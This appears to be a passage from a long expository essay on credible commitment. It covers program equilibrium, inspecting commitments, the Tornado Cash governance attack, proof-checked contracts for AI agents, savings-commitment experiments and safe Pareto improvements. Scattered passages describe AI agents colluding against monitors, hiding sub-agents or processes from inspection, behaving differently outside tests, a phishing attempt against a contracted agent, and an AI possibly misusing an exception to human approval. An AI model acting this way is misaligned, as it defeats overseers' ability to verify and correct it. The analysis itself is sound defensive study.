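| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
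| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. They would each get 2 if they both cooperated.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then makes the move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 0, because the other program defects, so neither has a reason to switch. The players cooperate even though they meet only once and no court, penalty or reputation holds them to it.

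A program that compares another program with itself needs access to its own code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that a programmer can provide this access by writing a program that reproduces its own text. It also mentions earlier theoretical discussions of such programs by McAfee (1984) and Rubinstein (1998).

However, exact matching is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an added comment, a note for human readers that doesn't change what the program does. Two players who both want to cooperate could end up with 0 because they formatted their code differently.

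One repair is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. This approach comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which analyses a program that searches all proofs up to a certain length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the logical system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit this program, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

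It is less obvious what happens when the program meets a copy of itself, since each copy will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that the two copies cooperate with each other.
2. If there is a short enough proof of P, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the logical system can prove it.
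4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. So there is a proof of P, and both copies find it and cooperate.

This works if the limit on proof length is high enough, and the two programs don't need to have the same text.

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when this cautious program meets its mirror image, a trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Both programs have the same limit on the length of proofs, so swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each into the other, and the two must make opposite moves. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 3 and the trusting program gets −1, however high the shared limit is. The trusting program finds no proof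 of defection even though its opponent does defect. An entrant that relies on any binding it has found no fault in follows the same rule as the trusting program.

Another repair is for a program to simulate its opponent before choosing a move. If both programs always did this, the simulations would never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the resulting move. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a copy that cooperates outright, and every copy above it then cooperates too. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 copies on average. A program that always defects could exploit this one only 5% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.15, compared with 2 from cooperating. With three players,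 each copy that didn't cooperate outright would have to simulate two others, so the simulations would multiply faster than they stopped if ε was below 1/2.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone. In a set of eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found some equilibria with full cooperation, one with cooperation 11 times in 18, and others with none. They also simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation, though this result assumes an answer to an open question about the length of certain proofs. With the opposite answer, 96% did. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that AI agents meant to check one another's work might use the same transparency to collude.

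Real programs can also be hard to read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do, and that a neural network's millions of parameters are hard for another agent to interpret. They instead represent each agent's strategy as source code, which a language model reads before writing a strategy in response. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a food-gathering game played on a grid. But the language model may still misjudge what a program will do.

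### From the code on display to the code that runs

All these results assume that the code each side reads is the code that runs, and that nothing outside the code can override it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists changes made after inspection among the practical problems for program equilibrium.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same problem for AI agents that adapt to one another's parameters. Each agent needs proof that the others are running the parameters they reported. If the agents rely on a mediator for this proof, one of them could bribe the mediator to misreport, and no single agent would have the evidence to expose it.

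Sun and colleagues describe two ways to keep a commitment intact after deployment. One is to supply a cryptographic proof that the agreed program produced each result. In 2023 this was feasible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but producing the proof made them 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to monitor the program and punish violations, which takes less computing. But punishment may not deter a violation that would bring in an enormous sum, and they mention that somebody exploited such a gap, causing a $20 million loss.

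Secure hardware offers a third way. Schlegel and Sun describe trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a computer that protect a program even from the machine's operating system. Through remote attestation, they can also show someone elsewhere which program they are running. Running language models this way slows them by less than 7%. But researchers have demonstrated several attacks on these environments, and attestation covers only what happens inside them. Schlegel and Sun observe that an agent that promises to forget something could keep a hidden copy unless the technology prevents it.

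### How good an inspection has to be

Suppose the incumbent in the entry game signs a commitment to fight that it cannot openly cancel. Before signing, it can secretly include a way out, at no cost, that would let it accommodate an entrant after all. The entrant then inspects the arrangement and, if there is a way out, finds it with probability *d*. The inspection never reports a way out that isn't there, whereas the noisy reports in Bagwell's example could be wrong in either direction.

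If the entrant finds a way out, it will enter, and each firm will get 4. If the inspection finds nothing, the entrant must decide whether to believe that the incumbent is bound. If an incumbent has a way out and expects to be believed, it gets 4 when the inspection finds the way out, which happens with probability *d*, and 10 otherwise. Its average payoff is 10 − 6*d*. Its payoffs are as follows.

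| | Entrant stays out if it finds nothing | Entrant enters even if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent has no way out | 10 | 1 |
| Incumbent has a hidden way out | 10 − 6*d* | 4 |

If *d* is 0 and the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 10 with or without a way out. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent gets 4 with a way out and 1 without. Keeping a way out never hurts the incumbent and sometimes helps, so the entrant should expect one, and it enters. The entrant could trust the binding only if incumbents gave up a free way out for no reason.

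Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for programs. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to its opponent. The outcomes of pure-strategy program equilibria are then just the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Duclaux and colleagues also apply the idea to testing. If inspectors see only how a program behaves in tests, the tests can deter misbehaviour only if real situations are indistinguishable from them.

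If *d* is above 0 but below 1, there are two pure-strategy equilibria:

- **With trust.** The entrant stays out if it finds nothing. The incumbent gets 10 without a way out and only 10 − 6*d* with one, so it doesn't keep one. The entrant is therefore right to trust a clean inspection.
- **Without trust.** The entrant enters whatever it finds. The incumbent gets 4 with a way out and 1 without one, so it keeps one. The entrant is therefore right to ignore a clean inspection.

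Even a 1% chance of detection can support trust, because an incumbent that expects to be believed loses 0.06 on average by keeping a way out. But such a weak inspection works only if the incumbent is almost certain to be believed. Let *s* be the chance that the entrant stays out after finding nothing, and *d* the chance that the inspection detects a way out if there is one. The incumbent then expects 1 + 9*s* without a way out and 4 + 6*s*(1 − *d*) with one, so it does better without one if *s* is above 1/(1 + 2*d*), or about 98% when *d* is 1%.

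| Chance that the inspection finds a way out | How likely the entrant must be to believe a clean inspection |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 98% |
| 10% | more than 83% |
| 50% | more than 50% |
| 90% | more than 36% |

If the inspection never misses, a clean result proves that there is no way out, and only the equilibrium with trust remains.

A fine for being caught with a way out can also remove the equilibrium without trust. If the entrant is going to enter regardless, an incumbent with a way out expects 4 minus *d* times the fine, where *d* is the chance of detection. Without a way out it gets 1, so it does better without one if the fine is more than 3/*d*. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine must be more than 30. If the inspection never finds anything, no fine helps, but a way out that cost more than 3 to build would deter the incumbent, because 3 is the most it could gain from having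 one.

An entrant may not know which equilibrium it is in, but it may have some idea of how common hidden ways out are. If half of all incumbents have one, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the chance that an incumbent is hiding one to below the usual threshold of 1/3 only if inspections detect more than half of hidden ways out. If nine in ten incumbents have one, inspections must detect more than 94%.

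The two firms have opposite interests in making the inspection work. The entrant gets 4 in the equilibrium without trust and 0 in the one with trust, so it has no reason to help the incumbent prove its sincerity. Leskelä makes this point about future AI systems that could make credible commitments only through costly verification. The target of a threat would have little interest in taking part, whereas both sides of a trade might pay for it. Leskelä concludes that costly verification is better suited to promises than to threats.

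### The Tornado Cash vote

In May 2023, the token holders who governed Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, approved a program whose author could later replace its published code. They voted on proposals, each of which pointed to a program on the Ethereum blockchain. If a proposal passed, the governance system would run its program.

According to the security company OpenZeppelin (2023), the attacker's proposal looked harmless and resembled one that had already passed. But it contained an extra function, which the attacker later used to replace the code at the address voters had approved. The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, enough to control the whole governance system.

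OpenZeppelin estimated that the attacker stole about $750,000 worth of tokens and that $275 million was at risk. Fortune reported that the attacker took more than $1 million over the following week. The token's price fell by half at one point. The attacker then proposed returning control to the community, and the proposal passed by an overwhelming majority. At the time, nobody knew whether the attacker would also return the stolen tokens.

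The voters could have read every line of the published program and still missed the danger if they had not asked whether its author could replace it. In the entry game's terms, an inspection limited to what the program did at the time of the vote had almost no chance of finding this way out. OpenZeppelin advised auditors to look for the features that made the replacement possible. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the auditing company CertiK, told Fortune that independent audits of proposals were necessary but not yet standard practice. Audits are expensive and delay votes, so a community that is rarely attacked may be tempted to skip them.

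Ethereum's developers later removed the means of replacement. Since an upgrade in March 2024, the instruction that used to delete a program does so only in the transaction that created the program, so an author can no longer delete an approved program and put another in its place. Authors can still build an upgrade mechanism into a program, but someone who reads the code can usually see it. The 2024 change helped later voters more than a better audit would have, because they no longer have to look for this way out.

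### What the committer did before the inspection

The Tornado Cash attacker changed the program after the vote. A committer can also arrange a way out before anyone starts to inspect it. Leskelä warns that an AI system could change its surroundings before it reveals its workings. Such a system might also have started processes that are now separate from it, which an inspection of the system itself would miss.

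The same could happen in a company. Suppose the incumbent's founder arranges for a holding company to dismiss the managers if a price war begins, and then hands the firm over to managers who don't know about the arrangement. An entrant that reads the firm's contracts and questions its managers will find that they sincerely intend to fight. But if the entrant comes in and they start a price war, the holding company will replace them with managers who accommodate the entrant.

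Leskelä does not think full disclosure is realistic. Any small difference in what two agents know could matter, so a rule against withholding relevant information would be impossibly strict. Inspectors might instead have to judge an agent partly by its origins and history, and by slight inconsistencies in its behaviour. They might also need much more computing power than the agent they inspect. Leskelä suggests that several agents could build a powerful arbitrator together, so that none of them could secretly bias it. However, he doubts whether the gains from better commitments would always justify the resources required.

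People discussing these ideas online have raised the related worry that an agent might have created hidden sub-agents. An agent that fixes its rule for cooperating and shows it to others lets them search it for mistakes. Another agent whose own code looks harmless could already have set hidden sub-agents to do this. One suggestion is for an agent to make only a small routine readable and let it govern just the matter at hand. This reduces the code that can contain an exploitable mistake, but it leaves more of the agent uninspected.

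It helps to judge the mechanism that enforces a binding separately from its surroundings. If a man who wants to stop smoking locks his cigarettes in a safe that won't open for a week, his wife can test the lock and the timer until she is almost certain that the safe will stay shut. To be confident that he won't smoke, she also has to consider whether he has another packet at work or will buy one, and she can't learn that by examining the safe.

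If either part is weak, the binding is weak. Suppose the checking mechanism fails 0.1% of the time, and something in the surroundings undoes the binding 40% of the time. If the two are independent, the binding fails about 40% of the time, and the entrant comes in. A perfect mechanism would still leave the failure rate at 40%. If the incumbent could instead cut the risk from the surroundings to 30%, the entrant would stay out.

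### Contracts that check every action

Another approach is to control what the committer can do instead of trying to read it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose such a system for AI agents that work on somebody's behalf. The parties write their agreement as precise rules, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or documents. Before each action, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove to show that the action will keep to the rules, whatever happens while it is under way. The agent then supplies a mathematical proof, which the Airlock checks, carrying out the action only if the proof is correct.

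In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit no more than €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 by a procedure both sides have agreed on. The Airlock holds the passport and a fee of €300. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. Later, someone emails the agent to trick it into sending the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

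Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under seven assumptions, what the rules are meant to protect stays safe from the start of the contract until it closes. They have also published computer-checked proofs. The result holds for any agent, including one trying to break the contract. A contract like the family's has only three possible outcomes: it never starts because its initial conditions don't hold, the agent proves it has met the goal, or the Airlock terminates it under the agreed terms. If a contract with a deadline starts, the final settlement or termination begins by that deadline.

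The guarantees are only as good as the assumptions.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | The description of each tool includes everything that can happen while it runs | A payment carries a fee that the description omits |
| Start and control | The contract starts within its rules, and the Airlock's own steps keep to them | The Airlock waits too long before closing a contract |
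| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified and carries out the same action that it checked | Somebody changes the payee after the check |
| Fidelity | The Airlock's records match the world | The records show a room as booked after the hotel has cancelled it |
| Adequacy | The written rules protect what the parties meant to protect | The flight and the hotel are for different dates |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock | The agent has separate access to a mailbox |

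Some of these assumptions can be proved from more specific conditions, such as a payment company's promise never to charge more than the authorised amount. Others depend on evidence or on someone taking responsibility for them. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that, before signing, the parties record who is responsible for each remaining assumption.

The family doesn't need to know what the agent intends, because the Airlock would block a forbidden payment regardless. The driver in the desert had no such safeguard and had to judge whether her passenger would pay. The parties do have to trust the Airlock, but people can examine one Airlock thoroughly and then use it with many agents, which is much easier than examining every agent. Its software is open, and remote attestation lets both sides check which version is running. Execution integrity and isolation together resemble the assumption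 behind program equilibrium that the displayed code is the code that runs and nothing outside can override it.

Earlier arrangements are still a problem under this system. Ciliberto and colleagues count every process that an agent starts as part of the agent, so isolation has to contain all of them. The descriptions of the tools also have to allow for what other people and services might do. If the agent had secretly started a process elsewhere before the contract began, isolation, coverage or fidelity could fail even though every proof was valid. Whoever sets up the contract would still have to look for such processes or prevent them from affecting anything the contract protects.

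The proofs also don't show that the system is practical. An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, so a contract could be safe and still never get the family its trip. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the practical evaluation to future work, which they say should measure whether contracts capture what people want, how often agents find the proofs they need, and how much useful work gets done at what cost. They also warn that enforceable agreements could make threats more credible or help people coordinate to harm others, and suggest that some contracts might need additional approval.

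The incumbent's threat to fight entrants is one such use. The Airlock can refuse forbidden actions, but it can't make anyone start a price war. Instead, it could hold a deposit of 5 from the incumbent. The contract would return the money if the incumbent proved by a set date that it had faced no entrant or had fought the one that came. Otherwise the money would go to a named charity. After entry, the incumbent would get 1 from fighting and −1 from accommodating, so it would fight.

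An entrant could read this contract, check the Airlock and confirm that the forfeited money would go to the charity. But suppose the charity had privately agreed to give back four-fifths of it. Accommodating would then cost the incumbent only 1, leaving it with 3, compared with 1 from fighting. The entrant would have to investigate the charity to discover this.

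## How much freedom to keep on purpose

An incumbent that secretly arranges to get its forfeited deposit back is cheating the entrant. But an incumbent may have an honest reason to want a way out, and it can write one openly into its commitment. For example, some entrants may come in whatever the incumbent does, perhaps because a government is paying them to. A commitment to fight can't deter them, so it only forces the incumbent into price wars with them.

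Let *s* be the share of entrants who are determined. Under a binding that nobody can undo, the incumbent gets 1 when it faces a determined entrant and 10 when an ordinary one stays out, for an average of

*s* + 10(1 − *s*) = 10 − 9*s*

Without a commitment, every entrant comes in and the incumbent gets 4, so the unbreakable binding is better than no commitment only if *s* is below 2/3. An escape clause could let the incumbent accommodate determined entrants but still oblige it to fight the others. If the clause worked perfectly, the incumbent would average 10 − 6*s*, which is better than it would get with the unbreakable binding or no commitment.

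| Share of determined entrants | No commitment | Unbreakable binding | Escape clause that works perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The clause works only if someone other than the incumbent can tell the two kinds of entrant apart. If the incumbent decided which kind each entrant was, it would call them all determined, and the commitment would deter no better than one it could drop at will.

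An independent arbitrator could decide instead. Ordinary entrants stay out as long as the arbitrator would mistake fewer than one in three of them for determined ones, which is the usual threshold in this game. The clause could also require a document, such as proof of the government subsidy, but obtaining it dishonestly would have to cost an ordinary entrant more than the 4 it gains if the incumbent accommodates it.

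### A saver with temptations and real needs

Someone who binds her later self faces the same difficulty. She wants to stop herself from wasting her savings, but she may also really need the money, and a tempted person can easily claim that she does. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out the best binding for such a saver.

Their saver divides an income between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. Before she decides, she learns how badly she needs money now, which the model represents by a number θ that averages 1. When she plans ahead, she values a division at

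θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*)

where *U* and *W* measure the satisfaction she gets from spending now and later. When the time comes to spend, she values it at

θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The lower β is, the stronger her temptation to spend now. If an outsider could verify her need, a contract could fix the right spending for each level of need, and temptation would do no harm. Amador and colleagues assume that only she knows her need, so all she can do in advance is choose which divisions to leave open.

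For example, suppose she has 90 to divide, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Let *U* and *W* both be logarithms, a standard way to represent satisfaction that grows more slowly as spending rises. The best rule is then to make her save at least 40, so she can spend at most 50 now.

| Need (θ) | Spending she would plan | Spending if free to choose | Spending under the rule |
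|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 49.1 | 54 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 54 | 58.7 | 50 |

Even for the greatest possible need, she would plan to spend only 54. If she wants to spend more, temptation must be part of the reason, so she loses nothing by ruling it out in advance. The best limit is lower than 54, because most people who want to spend nearly that much are also exaggerating their need. Here the best limit is 50. It binds everyone whose need is above 1, and 50 is what she would plan to spend for their average need of 1.25.

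Amador and colleagues prove that a minimum-savings rule is always part of the best arrangement, as long as the saver's need has an upper limit. Without that limit, leaving her completely free can be best. In the worst cases, the rule forces her to spend too little. With a need of 1.5, for example, she has to spend 4 less than she would have planned. The rule also lets her overspend a little when her need is small.

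A minimum-savings rule alone is the best arrangement only if greater needs don't become rarer too quickly. When θ rises by 1%, its probability density must not fall by more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) percent, which is 6% when β is 0.8. This must hold for every need up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. It holds in the example, where all needs are equally likely, and for almost any distribution of needs if temptation is weak enough.

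If the condition fails, savers can do better by also ruling out some amounts in the middle. Suppose they may spend 40 or 45 but nothing in between. Those who would have chosen an amount in the gap must then choose 40 or 45. If smaller needs are much more common than slightly larger ones, most will move down to 40, which offsets their temptation. In some cases, the best arrangement includes a penalty that the saver sometimes pays.

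A locked account is enough to implement a minimum-savings rule. The saver decides in advance how much to lock away until later and keeps the rest in an ordinary account with the same interest rate. The stronger her temptation to spend, the more she should lock away.

Amador and colleagues consider only which choices to remove, not contracts that pay the saver more in some circumstances than in others. Galperti (2013), in *Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*, shows that with such payments a saver can sometimes have both full commitment and full flexibility. In a simple version of Galperti's model, a saver who gives later benefits only 80% of their proper weight could sign up with a bank that pays her 20 cents for each dollar she deposits and charges her 20 cents for each dollar she withdraws. Each dollar saved would then cost her 80 cents, which exactly cancels her temptation, and she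 would still save less when she needed the money more. She could cover the bank's costs with a sign-up fee.

The bank can't see who has a self-control problem. A disciplined saver would also want the account designed for tempted savers, because she would collect more of its rewards and pay fewer of its charges. Galperti finds that a profit-seeking bank therefore makes that account less flexible than it should be. In one illustration, the ideal account would lead a tempted saver to deposit 2 or 1 in her two good cases and withdraw 1 or 2 in her two bad ones. The bank's account leads her to deposit 0.9 in both good cases and withdraw 0.5 in both bad ones.

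### Experiments with locked accounts

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a locked account with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 opened one. Each of those 202 chose either a date or a savings target and could not withdraw the money until reaching it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only special feature.

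The account had escape clauses for a medical emergency, a death in the family and a move out of the area. Clients had to show a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. Nobody used these clauses in the first six months. Clients with a savings target could also get around the restriction by borrowing the missing amount for five minutes and then withdrawing everything. Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did.

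After a year, clients chosen to be offered the locked account had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, a gain of about 80% on their original balances. This estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. Bank staff had also visited a third group to encourage them to save, without offering the locked account, and the average difference between that group and the offer group could have been due to chance. The share of clients whose balances rose by over 20% is better evidence, because a few big savers can't distort it. That share was 10 percentage points higher in the offer group than in the control group, and 6 points higher than in the encouraged group.

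Half of the locked accounts never received a second deposit, and only six of the 62 clients with a savings target reached it within the year. The lock kept money in but did not make anyone add more. Those who finished seemed to like the lock. All six clients who reached their target put the money into a new locked account, and clients left their savings in place in 109 of the 110 accounts that had reached their chosen date.

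Savers who want to limit their own withdrawals often prefer strict limits. In *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020) asked people in the United States to divide money between a freely accessible account and a commitment account. The commitment account was randomly assigned a 10% penalty for early withdrawal, a 20% penalty or a complete ban. In versions described in an early presentation of the work, both accounts paid 22% interest over a year, so the interest made saving attractive but gave no reason to prefer the commitment account.

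When the two accounts paid the same interest, the account with the complete ban attracted the most money, as Beshears and colleagues would expect from savers who know about their temptation. When the commitment account paid more interest, stricter penalties made less difference, probably because the higher rate also attracted people who were not looking to bind themselves. Across all versions, higher penalties sometimes increased deposits in the commitment account and never reduced them.

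A school-savings experiment in Uganda seems to point the other way. In *Loose knots*, Karlan and Linden (2025) randomly assigned 136 primary schools to one of two savings schemes or to a control group. Under both schemes, pupils put money into a box with two padlocks, and nobody could take any out before the end of the term. The schools then held a small market for school supplies. Pupils in 39 schools got their savings back as vouchers that they could spend only on educational items at the market, while pupils in another 39 got cash that they could spend on anything.

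Pupils saved more than twice as much when they knew they would get cash. The figures below are average deposits per pupil in 2011, in Ugandan shillings. Half of the schools in each scheme also held a meeting to explain to parents how to support their children's education.

| | With parents' meeting | Without parents' meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 3,600 | 2,910 |
| Vouchers | 1,260 | 1,510 |

Test scores rose only in the schools that combined cash with the parents' meeting. The gain was 0.10 standard deviations overall, with improvements in grammar and reading but almost none in mathematics. Karlan and Linden registered the study after it had ended and had not fixed an analysis plan in advance, so a gain in one group out of four is weaker evidence than the difference in deposits. They also cannot tell whether the deposits were the children's money or their parents'.

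The two experiments restricted different things. Beshears and colleagues varied how hard it was to withdraw money early, and savers could keep whatever they might need in the other account. Locking up a fixed sum and leaving the rest free sets a minimum on savings. Both Ugandan schemes locked the money until the end of term, and the vouchers also restricted what pupils could buy. That extra restriction added no protection against early withdrawal, and families may have had good reasons to want a choice of what to buy. J-PAL (2021), a research network that studies poverty, reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of commitment savings accounts and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

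### Savers who chose too small a penalty

A saver who sets her own penalty for breaking a plan has to predict how strong her temptation will be, and she may set the penalty too low. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found that many savers in another Philippine experiment apparently set theirs too low.

John offered 423 people an account that committed them to regular deposits, usually weekly, towards a goal such as school fees or house repairs. The typical deposit was 150 pesos. If clients fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, returned their savings and gave a penalty to charity. Clients chose the size of the penalty, subject to a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, depending on their goal. For comparison, John offered another group the same kind of locked account that Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

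| | Regular deposits | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Average gain in savings across everyone offered it, compared with the control group | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Share of clients who kept going | 45% completed the plan | 21% made another deposit |

The regular-deposit account produced a much larger average gain, although 55% of the people who opened one defaulted and paid a penalty worth about a day's wage. Most of the gain came from the 51 clients who completed their plans, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical client could expect.

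Emergencies don't explain most of the defaults. In John's survey, people reported emergencies at a rate of about 2.8% a week, spread over the whole savings period, but defaults came mostly at the start. Of the 63 clients who defaulted, 35 made no deposit after the first, and only ten made more than five. The account also let clients out without a penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a move or a natural disaster, and nobody used this option within six months.

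John's explanation is that clients underestimated their temptation. The woman in the earlier example gives later days half their full weight, so her temptation to put off her chore is 1. If she believes she will give them a weight of 0.55, she expects the benefit of 10 to count as 5.5 against an effort of 6. That is a temptation of only 0.5, so she thinks a penalty of 0.6 will be enough. When the day comes, she skips the chore, pays the penalty and is worse off than if she had made no commitment.

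In John's model, a saver chooses the smallest penalty that she thinks will work, because an emergency might force her to pay it. In the experiment, 80% of clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John also found that people whose choices showed a bias towards the present were less likely to sign up if they reported feeling strongly tempted, perhaps because they realised that the penalty they would need was too risky. Reported temptation is a rough measure of such self-knowledge, and the result is only suggestive.

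A bank could protect such clients by requiring a higher penalty, but only if it was high enough to make them save or deter them from signing up. A smaller increase would just make defaults more expensive. In John's survey of earlier experiments, data-entry workers kept their commitments unusually well. They could choose a contract that halved their daily pay if they missed a target, and those who chose it met the target 97% of the time. They had set themselves modest targets, and the penalty for missing them was large.

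### Why few people pay to be bound

Most people who were offered these accounts turned them down, even though the accounts cost little or nothing to open. Commitment devices are also rare in ordinary markets. Laibson (2015) argues in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that they often aren't worth their price, even to people who know they procrastinate.

Laibson's example is a task such as joining a pension plan. Each day of delay costs $5. The task takes an hour, and an hour of the person's time is worth $20 on average, more on busy days and less on quiet ones. She gives all future costs 70% of their full weight, so she tends to delay too long. She can either commit in advance to doing the task on the first day or leave herself free to choose the day.

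If the hour costs anything from $0 to $40 with equal probability, Laibson's equations imply that leaving herself free costs her $15.97 on average, including the losses from delay. Someone who never procrastinated would average $15, so procrastination costs her about $1. Committing to the first day would cost her $20 on average, about $4 more than staying free, because that day may turn out to be busy.

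Commitment helps when the cost of doing a task varies little from day to day. If an hour's task always costs someone between $15 and $25, leaving herself free to put it off costs her $23.07 on average, $3.07 more than setting a deadline. But Laibson estimates that finding and setting up a commitment contract would cost about $5, more than the deadline saves. If she believes she will give future costs 85% of their weight rather than 70%, she will think the deadline is worth only 72 cents.

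These figures depend on the task and on the assumed costs, and Laibson leaves open whether commitment is worth more in other situations. The conclusion that cheap or free devices are the most likely to be accepted fits the Philippine experiments, where more than a quarter of people accepted. It also means that people may have self-control problems even when demand for commitment is low. They may not recognise the problem, or they may value their freedom more.

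### Two demands for 60%

A saver who binds herself too tightly mostly harms herself, but when two parties bind themselves against each other, too little freedom can be disastrous for both. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two systems that want the same resource. Each can lock its successor into demanding 60% of it. If checking what the other has done takes time, both may lock in these incompatible demands before either finds out.

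Suppose two systems want a resource worth 100 and would split it evenly if neither locked in a demand. If only one locks in a demand for 60, the other accepts 40. If both do, they fight and each gets 10. A system that locks in the demand therefore gains 10 if the other has not done so, but loses 30 if it has, because it gets 10 instead of 40. Locking in the demand is worthwhile only if the chance that the other has done the same is below 1/4. If each does so with probability 1/4, they will fight one time in 16, and each will get 47.5 on average.

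One possible solution is an escape clause under which each system demands 60 but gives way if it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. However, a rival that knew about the clause could lock in its own 60 and be sure of getting it. Each system therefore has a reason to leave the clause out, just as the incumbent had to avoid an escape clause that ordinary entrants could use.

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes safe Pareto improvements, an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes the way the parties bargain so that all of them do better, whatever strategies they started with. The parties make the same demands as before but agree on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash, so they don't need to agree on what a fair division would be.

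In one version, the two systems agree in advance that if bargaining fails, they will simulate the war and divide the resource according to the result, so neither has to destroy anything. They can write the agreement as conditional programs. Each program makes its original demand, then proposes a milder outcome if the demands clash and the other program is of the same type. That outcome takes effect only if both programs propose it. Against any other kind of program, each follows its original strategy.

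Another version, called a surrogate goal, protects a system against threats. The system gives its successor an extra goal that the original system doesn't care about, such as preventing someone from drawing a meaningless pattern. The successor cares about this slightly more than about the harm that others might threaten. A rival therefore does slightly better by threatening to draw the pattern than by threatening the harm, and the successor gives in as often as it would have to the original threat. If the successor refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival only draws a meaningless pattern.

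According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) showed that, under certain assumptions, each party would choose to join an arrangement of this kind. The arrangement leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely to the other side's demands. In the example, each system would get at least 40 after a clash, the amount left if the other took its 60.

If both sides made the same demands as before, this would raise each side's average from 47.5 to about 49.4. But a system that knew it would get 40 after a clash would lose nothing by demanding 60. It would get 40 if the other side had locked in its demand, whether or not it locked in its own, and it would gain 10 if the other side had not. Both would then always demand 60 and end up with 40, less than the original 47.5. A sensible rival will therefore take part only if the arrangement doesn't encourage higher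 demands.

Researchers have not settled what this condition should be. A weaker version requires each side to make the same demand as it would if the other side refused to take part. A stronger version requires the demand it would make if it had known about the refusal before choosing. For example, a system that demands 60 from everybody would pass the weaker version, but it would fail the stronger one if it would have demanded only 50 when expecting a real war.

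The 2024 result also assumes that the parties commit independently, so neither can influence the other by moving first, although unpublished work from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the main argument may not need this. Each party must also expect that a rival who refuses to take part won't bargain harder against those who do. And each must be able to check what the other would have done in different circumstances, which is harder than checking what it did. Without that check, a system could inflate its demands and claim that it would have made them anyway.

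The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use such arrangements by default, but worries that an earlier commitment could rule them out. Surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. In the group's example, a developer forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could make an exception that lets the AI adopt one when it cannot consult humans. But the AI would then have to judge whether the exception applied, so the developer would need some way to stop it from misusing the exception.
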